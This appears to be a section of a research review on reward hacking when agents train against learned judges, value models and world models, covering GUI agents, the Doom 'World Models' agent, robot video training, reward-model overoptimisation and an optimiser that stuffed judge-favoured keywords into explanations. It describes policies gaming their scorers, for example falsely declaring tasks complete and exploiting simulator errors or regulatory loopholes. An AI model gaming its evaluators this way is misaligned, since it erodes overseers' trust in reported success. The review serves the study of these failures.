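
No published study appears to plot a GUI value model's predictions against live success during training. The obvious symptoms of exploitation are declaring a task complete too early and repeating an action that looks safe. The experiments described earlier contain hints of both, including VEM's shorter failed episodes and the Digi-Q agent that clicked the same button ten times. But neither paper reports whether the value model's scores rose as these behaviours became more common.

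The closest GUI study is *SeekJudge*, which trained agents on a learned judge's scores and used OSWorld's rule-based checks to measure success and reward hacking. The judge scores whole attempts, so it isn't a value model. It adds a continuous score for the attempt to twice the average of its step scores. The team trained two agents separately in three OSWorld domains, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks per domain.

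When scored by the rules, agents trained on the judge's score succeeded on 29.8% of test tasks on average, compared with 26.5% for agents trained on the rules themselves. The difference is 2.9 times its standard error. Agents trained on two other judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, averaged 24.8% and 24.1%. Any harm from optimising the first judge's score was therefore smaller than the benefit of training on it.

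These averages could still hide a late decline. Each one combines test results taken every 15 steps of training, so a policy that climbed to 40% and fell back to 20% could have the same average as one that stayed at 30%. The results also show why success should be measured on both training and test tasks. The Qwen3-VL-8B agent trained on the rules succeeded on 56.2% of its training tasks and 30.2% of its test tasks, while the one trained on SeekJudge's scores reached 48.9% and 31.6%. Judged by the rules, the first agent's extra success on training tasks was real, but it didn't carry over to new tasks.

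Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a vision-language model to judge from the final screenshot whether a desktop task was complete. They estimated how often the model wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts on each operating system, and used those rates to correct the reward for training with PPO.

A correction of this kind can balance rewards across operating systems, but it can't remove an exploitable error within one of them. The judge can only accept or reject, so the corrected reward also has only two values. As long as acceptance gives a higher reward than rejection, the behaviour that the judge accepts most often still gets the most reward.

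Producing the missing plot for VEM would take a little over four hours of interface time on one emulator. Testing ten saved versions of the policy on the 94 live tasks inferred earlier, at about eight steps per task, would require roughly 7,500 steps at two seconds each.

Plotting the value model's average score separately for the logged screens and the screens the policy reaches on live phones would help explain a fall in success. If both scores rose while success fell, the value model would be overrating the policy's actions even in live use. If only the score on logged screens rose, the problem would more likely be that the policy reaches screens it never practised on.

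### A learned game and a learned reward model

The best-known case of a policy exploiting a world model comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a level of the video game Doom. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict how the game would continue. A small controller then practised entirely inside the predicted game, with a reward for each time step it survived, up to 2,100.

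In some predicted episodes, the agent moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make the fireball disappear by moving in a certain way. These tricks didn't work in the actual game.

The remedy was to make the predictions more random. The network outputs a probability distribution over what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulator samples from it. At a low temperature, the game nearly always continues in the most likely way, so a trick that works once keeps working. At a higher temperature, a fireball sometimes follows the same movements. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at each temperature.

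| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 had an almost perfect proxy return but did no better in the actual game than a random policy, which survives about 210 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber measured the true return in the actual game and identified the behaviour responsible. The table compares finished controllers and doesn't show how each one changed during training, but it leaves little doubt that the policy exploited the proxy. Too much randomness also hurt performance, as the agent survived for less time at 1.30 than at 1.15.

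Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same problem in text generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

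They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold reward fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted for each proxy. The α term is the initial benefit of optimising, and the β term is the growing harm from the proxy's errors. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

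Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting policy.

In Digi-Q, success kept rising up to 16 candidates. Choosing the best of N samples moves a policy by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Digi-Q's experiment may therefore have covered only the rising part of the curve. The constants from text generation can't predict where a peak would be, though, because Digi-Q's Q-function scores single actions on a phone.

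The 2026 studies described below support the general pattern of over-optimisation, but they don't refit the formula. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, whereas in a 2026 study of image questions, larger policies exploited a faulty reward less often.

### Robots trained on predicted video

A robot experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) comes closest to plotting a learned judge's reward against true success over training. A vision-language model received the robot's observations on a nut-assembly task and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete. The policy trained only on that reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The judge had accepted attempts before the nut was assembled, and the policy learned to produce those false positives.

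The evidence comes from one example task, in which true success stalled rather than fell. It doesn't by itself prove that the policy could have learned the task from a correct reward. But exploitation is the natural explanation, because rewards rose without any real success and the judge made a visible mistake.

Other researchers trained robots inside predicted video, where image errors can also mislead the policy. In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The world model predicts the next few frames, then continues from its own predictions. The paper gives an example in which the world model shows a successful grasp, but the same actions fail on the real robot.

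They made three main changes to reduce the errors. The world model always receives the first real frame as a fixed reference, which limits drift in the scene. Some imagined episodes start near the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model predicts fewer frames before reaching it. Halfway through, they collected new episodes using the improved policy and retrained the world model on them.

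The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, for policies that started from one demonstration per task. Each training method used 2,500 episodes per task group from the benchmark's simulator. WMPO is an earlier method that trains in predicted video without WoVR's safeguards.

| Policy | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 13.8% |
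| Training in the benchmark's simulator | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO gained nothing on long tasks, which Jiang and colleagues suggest was because its world model was less reliable. But training in the benchmark's own simulator, which has no such prediction errors, also improved results on long tasks by less than one point. These tasks may have been too hard to learn with this much data. WMPO did improve the average over all tasks, so training on faulty video was useful overall.

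The larger improvement from WoVR is good evidence that its changes, taken together, help. It doesn't show how much exploitation they prevented, because the main results include success rates but not the corresponding rewards in the world model. On physical robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one platform and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, with 90 trials per policy on each. *WoVR+* (2026) extends the method to robots with several cameras and still treats the policy's drift from the world model's training data as a problem to control.

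Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the world model fixed and reduced the reward for suspicious predictions:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

R is the original reward, α sets the strength of the correction, and H is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how unreliable the predicted video is. A separate network learned to produce H by comparing predicted video with recordings of what the same actions really did. During policy training, its only inputs are the prediction, the actions and some earlier images.

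On 50 short clips, the network scored a clip that people had marked as false above one they had marked as faithful about 94% of the time. A measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction. The ensembles described earlier miss errors that all their members share. This detector has an advantage over them because it learns from real mismatches, although only for actions in its recordings.

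Average success on three LIBERO task groups rose from 48.7% to 63.7% with the softened reward. A version of WoVR with a fixed world model reached 60.9%. Training without the reliability estimate produced the result that most suggests exploitation.

| Task group | Reward | Step 80 | Step 120 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Original | 50.4% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| Object | Softened | 52.8% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
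| Spatial | Original | 61.6% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Spatial | Softened | 73.2% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Goal | Original | 60.4% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Goal | Softened | 60.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

On Object tasks with the original reward, success fell by 4.6 points between steps 120 and 200. Over-optimisation would produce a decline like this, but success kept rising in the other two groups. The percentages are consistent with 500 attempts per measurement, in which case a 4.6-point change could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues don't report the reward alongside these figures, so it isn't clear whether the proxy return rose as success fell.

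The softened reward can also fail to correct a false success, because the algorithm compares rewards within a group of imagined episodes and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. If a false success is the only rewarded episode in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.76. Softening helps only when the group also contains better episodes. With α = 0.3, if the only rewarded episodes in a group of eight were a true success with H = 0.2 and a false one with H = 0.8, their advantages would be about 1.8 and 1.4 instead of 1.6 each, so the policy would still learn from the false success.

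### Image questions and a judge's vocabulary

Two further cases involve language output. They have clearer measurements of the gap between score and quality, but are less similar to training a GUI policy on a learned value model.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. In the main task, a model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model evaluated the results but didn't supply this reward.

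As the smallest model trained, its reward rose while the quality of its responses fell, a pattern Yao and colleagues call a scissor curve. By the end, the evaluator classed 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking and rated its responses almost one point lower on a ten-point scale than the starting model's. On a separate set of chart questions, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its original level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its original level.

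They also checked whether training had created the failures. For each question, they compared the rewards of the starting and trained models and examined the cases where the reward had gone up. Hacking was more common in those cases than among all responses, which suggests that training was selecting for it. Researchers could apply the same check to VEM by taking screens where the trained policy's action scores higher than the starting policy's and having people decide which action is better.

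Larger models exploited the form-based reward less, with the hacking rate falling from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But even at 32 billion, the evaluator preferred the starting model's answer to the trained model's in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding a check against reference answers reduced that share to 26.4%.

The curves are clear evidence of optimisation against a bad reward, but the reward was a hand-written rule whose preference for refusals came from its design, not from gaps in training data. The evaluator also belongs to the same model family as the policies, so it may share some of their blind spots. The results are therefore better evidence of what optimisation can do than of how often a learned value model has such an error.

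*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of automatically improving agents for contract review and other tasks. One language model rewrote an agent's prompt, another judged the agent's work, and the system kept changes that improved the score. The agent's weights didn't change.

In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard opening full of those words to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. The optimiser had no prior information about the keywords and found them by trying changes and keeping the ones that scored well.

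This meets much of the standard of proof, because Wahi measured a separate outcome and identified the trick. The two pass rates probably come from different numbers of cases, since none of the listed suite sizes could produce both. The report also has only one author, and its figures come from single runs.

In a related case, Wahi's team tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 code directories, where its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time, so the judge was less accurate than the first result suggested. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

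That gap is a failure to generalise, not a decline during training. Part of it may also come from a change of labeller. Engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. If the judge was tuned on the engineers' 15, it was then tested on both new code and labels from a different source.

Wahi also reports a test in which the score rose by 11.1 points on training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This is some evidence that the change generalised across contracts. But a language model judged both sets, so a change that exploited its errors would have raised both figures.

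In another case, a data-processing bug marked some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the agent's correct tax rules.

### Whether a policy has to anticipate its scorer

One experiment offers evidence against exploitation of the simulator. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write plans for 72 simulated institutions, such as a company trading under securities rules. Gemini 3 Flash converted each plan into actions, worked out their effects and calculated a score. Some high-scoring plans exploited loopholes in the rules, which raises the question of whether the policy had found real loopholes or had only learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

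They collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, where one plan had earned points and the other hadn't. They asked the policy model which plan the simulator would score higher, then asked again with the order reversed. The model was right 53.7% of the time. It chose the first plan 66.0% of the time when that plan was better and 58.5% of the time when it was worse, so its answers depended mostly on position.

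The result makes it less likely that the model is engaging in one kind of exploitation, where it can reliably judge what the simulator prefers and chooses its plans accordingly. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the discovered strategies aren't simply a result of hacking the simulator.

Training can select for exploits even if the policy can't predict the simulator's score. If a policy sometimes uses a phrase that leads the simulator to overestimate profits, plans with that phrase earn more reward, and training makes the phrase more likely. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only about a thousand parameters and didn't use language, yet it exploited the learned model of the game.

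The test also doesn't distinguish errors in the simulator from good plans. A model might predict the scores well because it understands the rules, or badly because it can't assess the rules or the simulator. The paper doesn't specify whether the model tested was the starting model or one already trained on the simulator's scores.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues report better evidence from 32 environments based on real regulations. About 91% of the strategies found by reinforcement learning matched loopholes that regulators later closed. The same Gemini model judged the matches, but it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The high match rate is hard to explain if the policy had mostly learned quirks of the simulator.

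People also checked how the simulator had interpreted 64 plans from early, middle and late in training, and accepted its interpretation in 89.8% of their judgements. Reporting that figure separately for each stage would test for exploitation more directly, because if the policy were exploiting the simulator, misreadings that raised the score should become more common as training continued. Training lasted only ten rounds of six plans per environment, which limited the time for this to happen.

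### How far these cases apply to GUI value models

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, like VEM's policy, trained against a frozen model, so the error was not corrected during training. Both models learned from narrow data. Ha and Schmidhuber's recordings of random play contained little of the skilled movement that the controller later learned, and VEM's log has only one labelled action per screen. Unlike WoVR, VEM does not collect new episodes and retrain.

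The amount of training is harder to compare because the two methods use different data and learning rates for each step. By the earlier estimate, VEM's policy received at most about 1,500 updates at a low learning rate. The possible decline in HaWMPO came within 200 steps.

Value models have an advantage over the setups in the game and robot experiments, because a policy training on VEM's logged screens can't steer towards false situations the way the Doom agent did. VEM's policy also doesn't receive the value model's internal state, whereas the Doom controller received its world model's internal state as an input, which may have made that model's errors easier to find.

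A policy can still exploit a scorer that judges one step at a time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote one response to a prompt and received one score, and the gold reward still fell. This setup is closer to VEM's training than an imagined episode is, because in both cases the only way to exploit the scorer is to find an output it overrates.

A written response can vary in thousands of ways that might appeal to a judge, while most taps on a phone screen land on one of perhaps a few dozen buttons and links or do nothing. A policy therefore has fewer of the judge's errors to find through taps, and it can't use them for a keyword trick like the one in Wahi's case. It has more ways to exploit the judge when it types text or writes an answer.

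A small set of actions also has a disadvantage. Declaring a task complete, waiting and pressing HOME are available on almost every screen, so the policy will try them often, and an error in how the value model scores any of them could affect many tasks. If VEM's policy exploits its value model, the most likely sign would be that it starts choosing one of these actions more often fairly early in training.
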